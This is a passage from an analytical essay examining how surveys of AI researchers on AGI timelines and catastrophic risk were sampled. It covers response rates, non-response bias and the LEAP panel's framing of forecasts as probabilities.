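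Even so, an author list is a clear improvement on a conference poll. The organisers know whom they invited, so they can calculate a response rate and compare people who answered with people who did not. They can also use the same selection rule in later years. Most importantly, people get onto the list because reviewers accepted a technical paper, which has little to do with whether they believe in AGI. Optimists may still be more likely to go into AI, which an author list does not correct for.

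### Five surveys and their dates

Grace and her co-authors published the first of these surveys in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Baobao Zhang and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that survey, ran a similar one in late 2019 and reported it in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The last column of the table gives the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of HLMI.

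| Survey | Venues | Invitations | Answers | Response rate | HLMI date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | under 2,400 | 352 | above 15% | 2061 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | NeurIPS, ICML | 2,652 | 524 | 20% | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML (random half of authors) | about 4,300 | 738 | 17% | 2060 |
| ESPAI 2023 | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI, JMLR | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
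| ESPAI 2024 | the same six | 19,874 | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% | 2042 |

Two of the invitation counts are estimates. The 2022 figure is calculated from the number of answers and the response rate, and the 2016 limit is based on AI Impacts' remark that the response rate that year was somewhat higher than in 2023. The 2024 response rate of 10% is a share of all the addresses used. Calculated the same way, the 2023 rate was 14%, so the fall between the two rounds may be slightly smaller than the table suggests.

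The 2022 date also appears as 2059 in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). This summary describes the forecast as about eight years shorter than in 2016, because the wait until a 50% chance had fallen from 45 years to 37. But six of those eight years had passed between the surveys, so the date was only about two years earlier. Portfolio similarly compares 2016 with 2024, when the wait had fallen from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop come from the passage of time and 19 from a change in the forecast.

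AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the 2024 results. According to Portfolio, the organisers collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The researchers' forecast of 2042 therefore dates from the end of 2024.

In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues defined human-level machine intelligence as machines that can do "every or almost every task" that humans can do at present. This is an easier standard than ESPAI's and, other things being equal, should have produced an earlier date. But the date was practically the same as in the ESPAI rounds before and after it.

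Surveys of the same venues do not always agree. The median respondent to a 2019 survey gave a 2% chance that the long-run effect of human-level machines would be extremely bad, while the ESPAI medians for 2016 and 2022 were both 5%.

Applying the same rule in each survey produces a different group of people because the field has grown so fast. In 2022, AI Impacts wrote to about 4,300 people, half of the roughly 8,700 NeurIPS and ICML authors it could have invited. The 2016 survey invited fewer than 2,400 people, so at least 70% of those 8,700 had not been invited then. The stable HLMI date between 2016 and 2022 therefore does not mean that individuals kept their opinions. Researchers already on the list could have moved their dates earlier while newcomers with later dates joined.

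Zhang and colleagues partly dealt with this by contacting people who had answered in 2016 again. The researchers they contacted for the first time had similar beliefs about advanced AI to the 2016 respondents, so new entrants don't seem to have changed overall views much, at least over those three years.

### From two venues to six

In 2023 AI Impacts added four venues to its survey, and the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier. If authors at the new venues had expected faster progress, adding them could have caused the change.

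The answers rule this out fairly convincingly. Of the 3,270 people who opened the 2023 survey, 1,895 had published at NeurIPS or ICML and 1,375 only at the added venues. Grace and colleagues report a difference of a quarter of a year in the HLMI date. The difference was 6.3 years for full automation of labour, which was forecast to be 93 years away, and 4.5 years for playing all Atari games better than professional testers. For nearly all the other milestones, it was less than seven months.

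It isn't entirely clear which groups these figures compare. The table's heading refers to the two original conferences and the four new ones, while the text compares NeurIPS and ICML authors with the full sample. The second comparison would understate the gap between those authors and everyone else, because they make up 58% of the full sample. If A is their date and B is everyone else's, the full sample's date is roughly 0.58A + 0.42B, which differs from A by only 0.42 times the gap between A and B. The real gap would then be 0.25 / 0.42 years, or about seven months, for HLMI and 15 years for full automation. Seven months is still far too little to explain a 13-year drop.

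The result is also some evidence that NeurIPS and ICML authors don't share an unusual outlook, since the newly invited authors didn't disagree with them. Attendees of AGI conferences do share one, and the AGI group in Müller and Bostrom's survey had an earlier median date than the other groups.

But the six venues draw on overlapping groups of researchers. Of the people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, 529 had also published at one of the added venues in the same year. Many of the others had probably done so in another year, since researchers often send a rejected paper to the next conference. Authors at all six read much of the same literature and compete for the same jobs. Their agreement shows that it matters little which of these venues the organisers choose, but not what people who publish at none of them think. The comparison would also miss a bias in who answers if it affected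 authors at old and new venues equally.

Where respondents studied makes more difference than where they publish. Those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they were 39% of the respondents whose region Grace and colleagues could compare. The regional mix of authors at a venue therefore affects the headline date. A rise of ten percentage points in the share educated in Asia would move it about a year earlier, even if nobody changed their mind. A change in regional mix couldn't have caused the 2023 drop either, because the share would have had to rise by more than 100 points.

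### What a recent paper says about its author

Sarma and colleagues say that one strength of expert surveys is that respondents have direct knowledge of technical progress. In surveys that invite every author at chosen venues, a recent paper serves as evidence of that knowledge. Readers of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an illustrated summary of the 2023 results on the Effective Altruism Forum, debated whether this is enough. One objection was that such a broad group could hardly all be experts, let alone have relevant expertise. A commenter replied that the survey was aimed at machine learning researchers, and that calling them experts was not meant to suggest they knew anything special about risk.

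The reply is fair but limited, and headlines about what "AI experts" expect seldom reflect this distinction. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive. This eases the concern about self-selection, because it means that AGI enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. But it also means that most of the people behind the 2047 date had not made a special study of the question, which weakens the case for treating them as experts on it.

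The list also gives every author equal weight. A professor with 200 papers counts once, as does a doctoral student who ran the experiments for one of them. In 2023 the median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years. Because invitations go to people, a paper with twelve authors can add twelve names to the list. Opinions common in large research groups will therefore count for more than they would if each paper had one vote.

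All this affects the results only if senior researchers think differently. Grace and colleagues split respondents into four groups by years in the field, and again by number of citations, and found no significant difference in HLMI dates. The groups had only 36 to 65 people each, so these comparisons could have missed a difference of several years.

They had far more data on the possible outcomes, and here experience made some difference. The table shows the share of respondents who gave at least a 5% chance that the long-run effect of HLMI would be extremely bad.

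| Respondents | Share giving at least 5% |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 58% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56% |
| At least 10 years in their field | 51% |
| At least 20 years in their field | 48% |

A survey restricted to people with twenty years' experience would have reported slightly less worry, with "nearly half" in place of "more than half". Restricting it to highly cited researchers would have changed almost nothing. Counting students equally with professors therefore doesn't seem to have distorted this result much, though it's reasonable to object to it in principle.

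### Researchers who do not publish

The people missing from the list are harder to assess. According to Portfolio, the organisers of the 2024 survey accept that it probably underrepresents researchers at frontier companies, which build the most advanced AI systems. These companies have published less and less at the six venues in recent years, so fewer of their researchers get onto the list.

The effect on the headline date is limited by the size of the missing group. Let m be the missing group's share of the whole field, and let F̄(t) be the survey's mean curve, which reaches 50% in 2047. Take the most extreme case, in which every missing researcher is certain that HLMI will arrive very soon. The whole field's average probability is then

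m + (1 − m) F̄(t),

and it reaches 50% when F̄(t) = (0.5 − m) / (1 − m). If 3% of the field is missing, this is 48.5%, so the corrected date is the year in which the survey's own curve reaches 48.5% instead of 50%. The curve rises from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about two percentage points a year, so the date would move by about nine months.

| Missing share of the field | Point on the survey's curve that becomes the 50% date | Approximate change in the 2047 date |
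|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49.5% | 3 months earlier |
| 3% | 48.5% | 9 months earlier |
| 10% | 44.4% | 3 years earlier |
| 30% | 28.6% | 11 years earlier |

The same formula works for a median. If everyone in the missing 3% would give an earlier date than the median respondent, the corrected median is the answer 48.5% of the way up the sorted list. In a list of 1,000 answers, the median moves from the 500th to the 485th.

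Leaving out a small group, then, is nearly harmless for describing what the field believes, but it can matter for forecasting. Suppose that the missing 3% have worked with unreleased systems and know that HLMI is three years away. Adding them to the 2023 survey would still give a date in the 2040s, because their answers would count no more than anyone else's. Anyone who wants a small group's knowledge has to ask the group separately, because a broad average would hardly reflect it even if the group took part.

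Researchers at frontier companies may not know more than others. They have seen results that others haven't, but some took the job because they already believed AGI was close, and many would profit if investors believed it too. As with attendees of AGI conferences, a survey can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of self-selection.

The industry researchers who took part had all published, so they can't represent those whose employers prefer that they don't. In 2023, respondents in industry and in academia both gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. This suggests that working for a company doesn't in itself change people's views on this question, but the comparison leaves out industry researchers who don't publish.

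Under-coverage can also distort the trend between rounds. If frontier researchers expect HLMI sooner than others and each new list contains fewer of them, the published dates will fall more slowly than opinion in the whole field. The table gives a rough limit on this effect. Even if the missing share had grown from 3% to 10% between the 2023 and 2024 rounds, the date would be off by about two more years, so the five-year fall from 2047 to 2042 might have been a seven-year fall.

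### A larger survey and a different community

O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) surveyed AI researchers, mainly about the governance, risks and harms of AI. Their sample was 53% larger than that of the 2023 ESPAI, which makes about 4,250 people. Their response rate was only 4%, which implies that they sent roughly 100,000 invitations.

The larger sample improves precision only slightly. For an opinion shared by half the respondents, random error is about 1.9 percentage points either way with 2,778 respondents and 1.5 points with 4,250. The low response rate matters more because it allows for more non-response bias, though it doesn't prove there was any.

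AI Impacts judges this survey worse than its own in most relevant ways. It criticises the response rate and the opaque way O'Donovan and colleagues selected the survey population themselves. It also says they don't appear to report any effort to reduce or measure non-response bias, and that they apparently excluded 20% of completed questionnaires. AI Impacts runs a rival survey and made these criticisms in a document defending its own methods. The complaint about transparency is a good one, since anybody can look up who published at six named venues, although AI Impacts also used its own judgement in choosing those six. The complaint about exclusions is weaker, because AI Impacts left 23% of its own respondents out of the 2024 analysis. The gap in response rates has also narrowed, with ESPAI's down to 10%.

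Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, apparently this one, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. In the 2024 ESPAI, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Portfolio rightly says that the first result does not refute the second. A researcher can think that a catastrophe has a one-in-ten chance and still name misinformation as their main concern. The different questions could explain the contrast even if both surveys had reached the same people.

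The NLP Community Metasurvey (Michael and colleagues, 2022) covered researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The field has its own conferences, none of which are among ESPAI's six venues. Grace and colleagues report that 327 people took part from a target population of 6,323, or about 5%. The organisers asked whether people agreed with a series of statements, and 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They did not ask for an AGI date.

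So concern about catastrophe extends beyond authors at the big machine learning conferences. It is impossible to compare the levels of concern, because "plausibly" might mean a 1% chance to one person and 30% to another.

Michael and colleagues also asked respondents to predict how their colleagues would answer, which ESPAI does not do in this form. Respondents predicted that 47% would agree that scaling up existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, but only 17% did. Researchers can evidently be quite wrong about what others in their field believe, which is a good reason to survey a field rather than rely on a few prominent members to describe it.

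## Who declines to answer, and how much it can change the result

About nine in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2024 survey did not answer. How much this matters depends on what they would have said. Let r be the share of invited people who answer and M the mean of their answers, and let N be the mean that the others would have given. The mean for everyone invited is then rM + (1 − r)N. The organisers see only M, so their error is

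bias = (1 − r)(M − N).

The bias from non-response is the share of people who did not respond, multiplied by the difference between the average answers of respondents and non-respondents. The formula also works for the percentage who hold a given opinion, if each person counts as 1 when they hold it and 0 when they don't.

A survey with a low response rate can be less biased than one with a high rate. If 10% of people answer and their mean differs from the nonrespondents' by two points, the result is off by 1.8 points. If 70% answer and the difference is twenty points, the result is off by six. Critics and defenders of these surveys argue a lot about response rates, probably because organisers publish them, while nobody can observe how the nonrespondents would have answered.

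Without information about non-respondents, we can only loosely bound the share of everyone invited who hold a given view. In the 2024 survey, about 10% of the people invited answered, and 51% of those respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5% (0.10 × 51%), if no non-respondents shared this view, to about 95% (5% + 90%), if all of them did. For the 38% of respondents in 2023 who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, the range is 6% to 91%. The median among everyone invited could be anything, because non-respondents are the majority.

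These extremes are implausible. For the 5% figure to be right, every worried researcher on the 2024 list must have answered, but only about one in nineteen of the rest. Evidence about the non-respondents can narrow the range. Organisers have looked for it in public records, in later contact with the same people, and in the behaviour of people who started the survey.

### What public records show

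Organisers can look up non-respondents' jobs, publications and education without their help. In 2016, 352 of the 1,634 authors contacted answered, or about 21%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares 406 respondents with 399 randomly chosen non-respondents. (It is unclear why the comparison has more respondents than the survey.)

| 2016 survey | Respondents | Non-respondents |
|---|---|---|
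| Women | 5.4% | 10.0% |
| Undergraduate degree from Asia | 30.5% | 34.3% |
| Mean number of citations | 2,741 | 4,528 |
| Mean years in the field | 8.6 | 11.1 |

Grace and her co-authors call these differences small. That is fair for region, where the gap could easily be due to chance, but non-respondents had about 65% more citations on average and had worked in the field two and a half years longer. Neither citations nor seniority predicted when respondents expected HLMI, which is a better defence of the result. If the same is true of non-respondents, the shortage of senior people did not change the predicted date.

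The 2019 survey showed a similar pattern. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that, compared with non-respondents, respondents had lower h-indexes (a measure of how much a researcher publishes and how often others cite that work) and were more likely to work in academia. The share of men was nearly the same, at 91% of respondents and 89% of non-respondents.

For 2023, Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer as the average person invited. AI Impacts puts women's response rate at about 66% of the average and that of people with Asian undergraduate degrees at 84%. (Grace and colleagues describe the 66% as a ratio of respondents to non-respondents, which would put women's response rate at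 about 70% of the average and makes little difference to the results.)

Women who answered in 2023 expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, so having too few of them should make the results look slightly too extreme. Women were about 10% of the people invited, so at 66% of the average response rate they would be 6.6% of respondents. If, as an extreme case, every woman put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero, the mean for everyone else would have to be 9% / 0.934, or 9.6%, to produce the overall mean of 9%. Restoring women to 10% of the sample would then give a mean of 0.9 × 9.6%, or 8.7%, which is lower by about a third of a percentage point.

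The regional gap matters more because the group is larger. If people with Asian undergraduate degrees answered at 84% of the average rate, they should have been about 46% of respondents instead of 39%. Their HLMI date was 11 years earlier than everyone else's, so correcting their share would move the 2047 date about ten months earlier. It would also raise the risk estimates a little, because their median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for European and North American graduates. AI Impacts points out that this bias is the opposite of the one critics suspect.

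Joshua Blake, a commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, wished the organisers had corrected for such gaps by weighting, which counts each answer from an under-represented group slightly more. He expected only small effects, and the calculations above support this. But weighting assumes that the women who answered think like the women who did not, and likewise for every other group. If sceptics of both sexes and from every region ignored the invitation, weighting by sex and region would not remove the bias.

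### Testing opinions directly

In the 2019 survey, researchers had a rare chance to compare the opinions, as well as the careers, of people who replied and people who didn't. Zhang and her co-authors contacted 352 people from the 2016 survey again. Of these, 84 replied, and the researchers could match 49 to their earlier answers. They therefore knew what those who didn't reply had thought three years earlier.

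In 2016, the combined forecast of the 49 people who later took part again gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2062. The same calculation for all the 2016 respondents gave 2058. If AGI enthusiasts were the keenest to answer, we would expect these 49 to have given the earlier date. Region may partly explain why they gave a slightly later one. Only 14% of those who replied in 2019 had an Asian undergraduate degree, compared with 29% of those who did not reply, and in 2016 Asian respondents had expected HLMI in 30 years and North Americans in 74.

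A difference of four years in a sample of 49 could also be due to chance. Everyone in this comparison had been willing to answer a survey about AGI at least once, so it is weak evidence about people who never would.

In their 2012–2013 survey, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI) and 17 from the hundred most cited authors. They pressed them by personal email to answer, and three did, one from the conference and two from the most cited group.

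The two highly cited authors expected human-level machines much earlier than their group had. The published differences imply that the pair's average 50% date was 2025, compared with a group median of 2050. The philosophy conference attendee gave a date later than their group's median, by either 35 or 55 years, because the two published comparisons for this person disagree. Müller and Bostrom report no support for the worry that non-respondents expect later dates, but they add that the sample is too small for confident judgement.

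Their caution is justified, and not only because the sample is small. Twenty-five of the 28 still refused, and the three who answered after a personal email were probably less opposed to the exercise than the rest. With a response rate of 11%, the test is open to the same non-response bias it was meant to check for.

At least one person, the PT-AI keynote speaker Hubert Dreyfus, refused because of his views on AI. He told the organisers that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". He considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided and the questionnaire a waste of time. The letter to the most cited authors asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile, but such an appeal is unlikely to persuade someone who objects to the questions themselves.

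Adding Dreyfus alone to the 43 conference attendees who answered would have changed almost nothing. But 45 of the 88 attendees did not answer, so the response rate was 49%. If all 45 had agreed with him and ticked "never", the median answer would have been "never" instead of 2048. There is no sign that they all agreed with him. About 15 of the 88 had come for a workshop on philosophy and the web, and Müller and Bostrom say that some of them did not answer. Those people may have felt that a questionnaire about machine intelligence was not for them.

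### The case against the 2022 and 2023 surveys

The best-developed criticism of the recent AI Impacts surveys on non-response comes from a commenter called lilly, in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. The commenter argues that many AI researchers are not very concerned about risk, and that these researchers have less reason to open a survey about the future of AI and would have answered differently from those who did. Respondents are also more likely to know the earlier AI Impacts surveys, lilly says, and may share the outlook that goes with knowing them. Lilly concludes that nobody can rule out bias when the non-response rate is 85% and there is good reason to expect it.

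Grace and colleagues defend the response rate as typical. They cite an analysis of 199 surveys by Hamilton (2003), in which the median rate was 26% and the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was about 10%. Lilly replies that 26% is much higher than their 15%, especially as few of those surveys can have paid anything like $50 a person. She adds that many expert surveys may not be very useful, so being typical of them is a poor defence. Some medical journals refuse surveys with low response rates. By her account, *JAMA* asks for more than 60% and the *BMJ* for more than 65%.

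She also reports that a computer science professor sympathetic to concerns about AI risk had criticised the previous survey for similar reasons. Its results did not match the professor's impression of the views of friends and colleagues. Finally, lilly objects that people cite the survey because its results are compelling to readers who won't check the methods, and admits that she has cited such results herself.

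Part of AI Impacts' own account strengthens her case. AI Impacts accepts that people who work professionally on existential risk from AI are probably more likely to take part. They often know about the survey and are enthusiastic about it. A handful wrote in to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited, while nobody seems to have done so for colleagues who dismiss the subject.

A survey can have a typical response rate and still be biased, so lilly is right on that point. But the journals' thresholds are weaker evidence than she suggests. The worst-case range for a percentage is as wide as the share of people who didn't respond, so a survey that just met a 60% threshold could still be uncertain by 40 percentage points. Her central claim, that unconcerned researchers stayed away, needs evidence about opinion, which comparisons of sex, region, citations and workplace cannot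 provide.

### AI Impacts' replies

AI Impacts says that most people could not have declined because of the questions on risk, since they didn't know the survey would include them. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress". This reply addresses the concern that people's opinions about risk affected whether they responded. But the emails also named some of the organisers and their institutions and linked to past surveys, which had attracted a lot of press coverage, so some people will have guessed that the survey would ask about risk.

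In 2023, 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything. They could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. Adding them to the sample would change the result most if all 492 had left because they thought the risk negligible. The share who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome would then fall from 38% to about 32%.

AI Impacts cites informal trials from 2022 as evidence on whether the organisers' reputation attracted a particular kind of person. Grace sent invitations with different combinations of logos and affiliations, including Oxford, the Future of Humanity Institute, MIRI, AI Impacts and none. All the logo combinations got response rates of 8–9% before reminders. Rates varied more with the affiliations, but in no sensible pattern. Oxford alone did especially well, and Oxford with the Future of Humanity Institute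 did especially badly. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, because she sent small batches one after another and changed other parts of the email at the same time.

Even a careful version of the test could not have shown whether the logo biased the results, because it measured how many people answered and not what they thought. A MIRI logo might attract ten worried researchers and put off ten sceptics, which would change the results but not the response rate. AI Impacts has a better argument against bias from the organisers' reputation. MIRI was much less famous in 2016, and AI Impacts was almost unknown, yet the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was also 5% then. People who studied in the United States are also more likely to recognise the organisers than people who studied in Asia, but those who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates of risk.

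Payment should help by giving people with no interest in the future of AI a reason to answer. It also favours people to whom $50 matters. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who replied to lilly in the same discussion, thinks payment reduces selection by opinion but makes academics and junior employees more likely to respond. If so, the organisers could measure the bias that payment added, but not the one it reduced.

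AI Impacts also infers that few people would have declined the invitation because of questions about extinction. In 2023, 95% of respondents finished the survey, and on average 96% of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. If questions about extinction drove sceptics away, some respondents should have left when they reached them, but very few did.

AI Impacts calculates that the median answer in its 2023 survey would still be 5% even if the 5% of people who left early and another 5% who skipped an extinction question were the least worried in the survey. This tells us less about people who never started. Someone who has already begun and finds the questions annoying can carry on and earn $50 for about 16 minutes' work, while someone who deletes the email hasn't begun at all.

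Earlier surveys were less complete. In 2022, 73% of respondents finished the survey. That year, 559 of the 738 respondents answered the question about long-run outcomes, and 48% of those 559 gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. If the other 179 had all answered and given a lower chance, the share would have been 36%. In the 2019 survey, 214 of the 524 respondents did not answer the forecasting questions, although some may never have seen them because of a technical error. The main 2019 forecast uses answers from 289 people, or 11% of those invited.

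AI Impacts' most persuasive reply is that respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment as the whole sample, 5%. These respondents said they had given the subject "a little" or "very little" thought, meaning they had discussed it a few times at most, so they are unlikely to have taken part in order to raise the alarm.

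At the other end, 10.3% said they had thought about it "a great deal", a group that probably includes nearly everyone who works on AI safety. If all of them gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, removing them would lower the share of respondents giving such an answer from 38% to about 31%.

So an excess of committed safety researchers did not produce the results. But lilly mainly complained about a shortage of unconcerned people, and this evidence does not rule that out. A researcher who finds the idea of human extinction ridiculous has probably not given it much thought, and may also be especially likely to ignore the survey invitation. If so, the "very little thought" group is missing its most dismissive members, which makes its median too high, and the median of the full sample is too high for the same reason.

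In 2024, AI Impacts added a link that let people say why they were declining. Only 12 people used it, and two of them gave reasons related to their opinions, among other reasons. They did not want the survey to encourage advocacy for slowing AI down, or to draw attention to long-term risks at the expense of "systemic problems". If the same proportion of all non-respondents, one in six, had declined for such reasons and would have given less than 10%, and the rest resembled respondents, the 2024 share would fall from 51% to 43%. Twelve volunteers are a poor basis for that estimate. AI Impacts also notes that people who say they have no time might find some if they were more worried.

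### How strong the effect would have to be

Christiano asked lilly how large she thought the bias was, and offered a way to think about it. Suppose that worried researchers are k times as likely to answer as the rest. If p is the share of respondents who are worried, the share among everyone invited is

q = p / (p + k(1 − p)).

In the table, "worried" means giving at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome (2023 survey) or of extinction or similar disempowerment (2024 survey).

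| How often worried researchers answer, relative to others | True share, 2023 | True share, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds as often | 48% | 61% |
| Equally often | 38% | 51% |
| 1.5 times as often | 29% | 41% |
| Twice as often | 23% | 34% |
| 3 times as often | 17% | 26% |

Christiano thinks a threefold difference in response rates is implausibly large, and even a twofold difference would surprise him. The biggest demographic differences, such as the one between academia and industry, were about 1.5-fold, and he sees no obvious reason for opinions about risk to matter more when the invitation doesn't mention risk. He also thinks that if one opinion could double the response rate, many others should have similarly large effects, and that so many strong influences are unlikely to operate at once. If response rates differed by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, he would expect the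 true figure behind a reported 40% to be between 30% and 50%.

That range seems reasonable, though the comparison with demographics is only an analogy. Nobody has measured the ratio for opinions. Lilly did not offer a figure of her own.

The calculation also shows that some findings are more fragile than others. In 2023, researchers who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome would have had to answer more than five times as often as others for their true share to be below one in ten. So it is quite safe to say that a substantial minority of the invited researchers were worried. The claim that the median researcher gives at least 5% is much less secure. On the long-run outcomes question, 58% of respondents gave 5% or more, so the true median would be below 5% if those people were only 1.4 times as likely to answer as the rest. That is smaller than the difference in response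 rates between academia and industry. AI Impacts calls it highly implausible that researchers strongly motivated by concern about risk produced the 5% median. That is probably right, but a mild reluctance to answer among unconcerned researchers would be enough to produce it.

Christiano notes that non-response distorts comparisons between questions or between years less than it distorts individual results. If the same kinds of people decline each time, the bias mostly cancels out. This gives some reason to trust the fall in HLMI dates, but the response rate also fell between 2023 and 2024, and the people who stopped answering may not have been typical.

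Lilly suggested inviting only about 4,000 people and paying them $100 each. At a 30% response rate this would cost $120,000, less than the roughly $138,000 she estimates respondents received in 2023. Grace replied that she had tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate". Lilly found this hard to believe. Even doubling the response rate to 30% would only narrow the worst-case range from 85 points to 70.

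An experiment that varied the payment would be more useful. AI Impacts suggests offering some people much more than $50 and estimating the effect. If noticeably more people responded when offered the larger sum, and that group gave lower estimates of risk, this would be direct evidence that unconcerned people had been declining to answer. If the estimates stayed the same, lilly's objection would be much weaker, although people like Dreyfus would presumably refuse however much they were offered.

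## Panels and rosters: other ways of deciding who is an expert

Organisers can get a much higher response rate by inviting fewer people and choosing each one individually. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts, and 51 (55%) responded. That leaves far less room for non-response bias than the 10% response rate of the 2024 AI Impacts survey. But even a 100% response rate would not show whether the organisers had invited only people who agree with one another.

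Some organisers let an outside body choose the experts. Müller and Bostrom wrote to members of the Greek AI association and to the hundred most cited authors in the field, and Walsh counted fellows of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers among his robotics experts. The main advantage of honours, membership and citations is that they leave little to the organiser's taste, but they also favour past work. Citations take years to build up and fellowships usually come late in a career, so a professor known for a method that few people still use will qualify more easily than a 28-year-old who trains today's largest models. Citation counts also favour crowded subfields, where more people can cite each paper, and a national association mostly represents one country.

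None of these rules tests whether a person has thought about AGI, so organisers who care about that usually pick the participants themselves.

### When the organisers pick the experts

Schuett and his co-authors, all at the Centre for the Governance of AI, selected people in four steps. They chose sectors (AGI labs, academia, civil society and a mixed category that included government and consulting firms), then organisations within each sector, then people within each organisation. Finally, they added some people who belonged to none of those organisations. They judged expertise by people's roles and by the number, quality and relevance of their publications. They also considered who was likely to be available and willing, so the high response rate may partly reflect that they didn't invite people who would have declined.

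The respondents rated 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, 85% agreed with a given statement and fewer than 5% disagreed. Seven practices each had 98% agreement, including audits by outsiders and red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

Few people in this sample would probably have objected to the statements. The organisers selected people for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and someone who considers AGI a distant fantasy has little reason to work in that field. The organisers also took the statements from labs' existing practices and plans, published proposals, and conversations with experts and colleagues, so some respondents may have been rating their own ideas. The near-unanimity is useful for drafting best practices, which was the purpose of the survey, but it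 is very weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

A better balance of sectors would hardly have changed the result. The average rating was 1.54 among people from AGI labs, 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia, so any mixture of these three groups would have an average within that range. The choice of people within each sector matters more, and outsiders can't reproduce it, because another team could follow the same four steps and end up with a different list.

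Lab staff were the most supportive of rules for labs. Schuett and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant, but they appear to have treated each rating as a separate observation even though each person gave dozens of ratings, which would exaggerate the significance. They found no significant difference between sectors on any individual statement.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

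In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people for forecasts every month and is due to run until 2028. The institute recruits people for their standing in one of four fields, whether or not they work on AGI.

| Group | Members | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | 41 are professors, 30 of them at top-20 institutions |
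| AI industry | 76 | 20 work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia |
| Economists | 68 | 54 are professors, and 30 of the group are at top-50 economics institutions |
| AI policy | 119 | Staff of think tanks and similar groups, such as Brookings, RAND and AI Now |

The institute also questions 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. Only the superforecasters were selected for forecasting skill, based on their results in earlier geopolitical tournaments. Most of LEAP's questions have checkable answers, so the institute will be able to score everyone's forecasts as events unfold.

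A roster like this can include company researchers who no longer publish and so don't appear on author lists. But the 20 people at the five leading companies are only 6% of the 339 experts, too few to have much effect on a combined median. A headline about what LEAP's "experts" expect therefore describes a group in which policy specialists, at 35%, outnumber computer scientists.

So far the mixture of expert groups does not seem to matter much. The institute compared each pair of groups on every question for which a higher or lower answer clearly meant more AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about 20. The institute considers this close to chance, although it is about half again as many as expected. The excess is hard to interpret because the same people appear in many of the comparisons.

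This contrasts with the AGI conferences, whose attendees expected human-level machines much sooner than other researchers did. Perhaps a person's profession has little influence on their forecasts, or perhaps the economists and engineers who agree to make forecasts about AI every month for three years are unusually alike. We can't tell which from the panel, because it doesn't include people who would never agree to that commitment.

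### How a vote share became a probability

In one of LEAP's early questions, the institute described three scenarios for what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. Respondents had to predict what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at that time, choose each scenario as the best match for reality. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours, and can plan and book a family holiday. In the rapid scenario, it writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and reduces years of research to days or weeks.

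The average expert predicted 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The Forecasting Research Institute presented these figures as probabilities in its report and in its announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, so the average expert appeared to see a 23% chance of rapid progress. In November 2025, a critic objected in a post on the same forum titled *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*.

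The share of the panel that an expert expects to choose an outcome can differ from the probability they give that outcome of winning. Suppose one expert, Anna, is certain that the panel will split, with 28% choosing slow, 49% moderate and 23% rapid. Another, Ben, is certain that the panel will be unanimous and thinks there is a 23% chance that it will choose rapid. If Ben reports the average of the possible results, his answer for rapid is 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%. Anna's answer is also 23%, but she sees no chance of rapid winning the vote. Because their answers are the same, the survey results don't show that only Ben's is also a probability.

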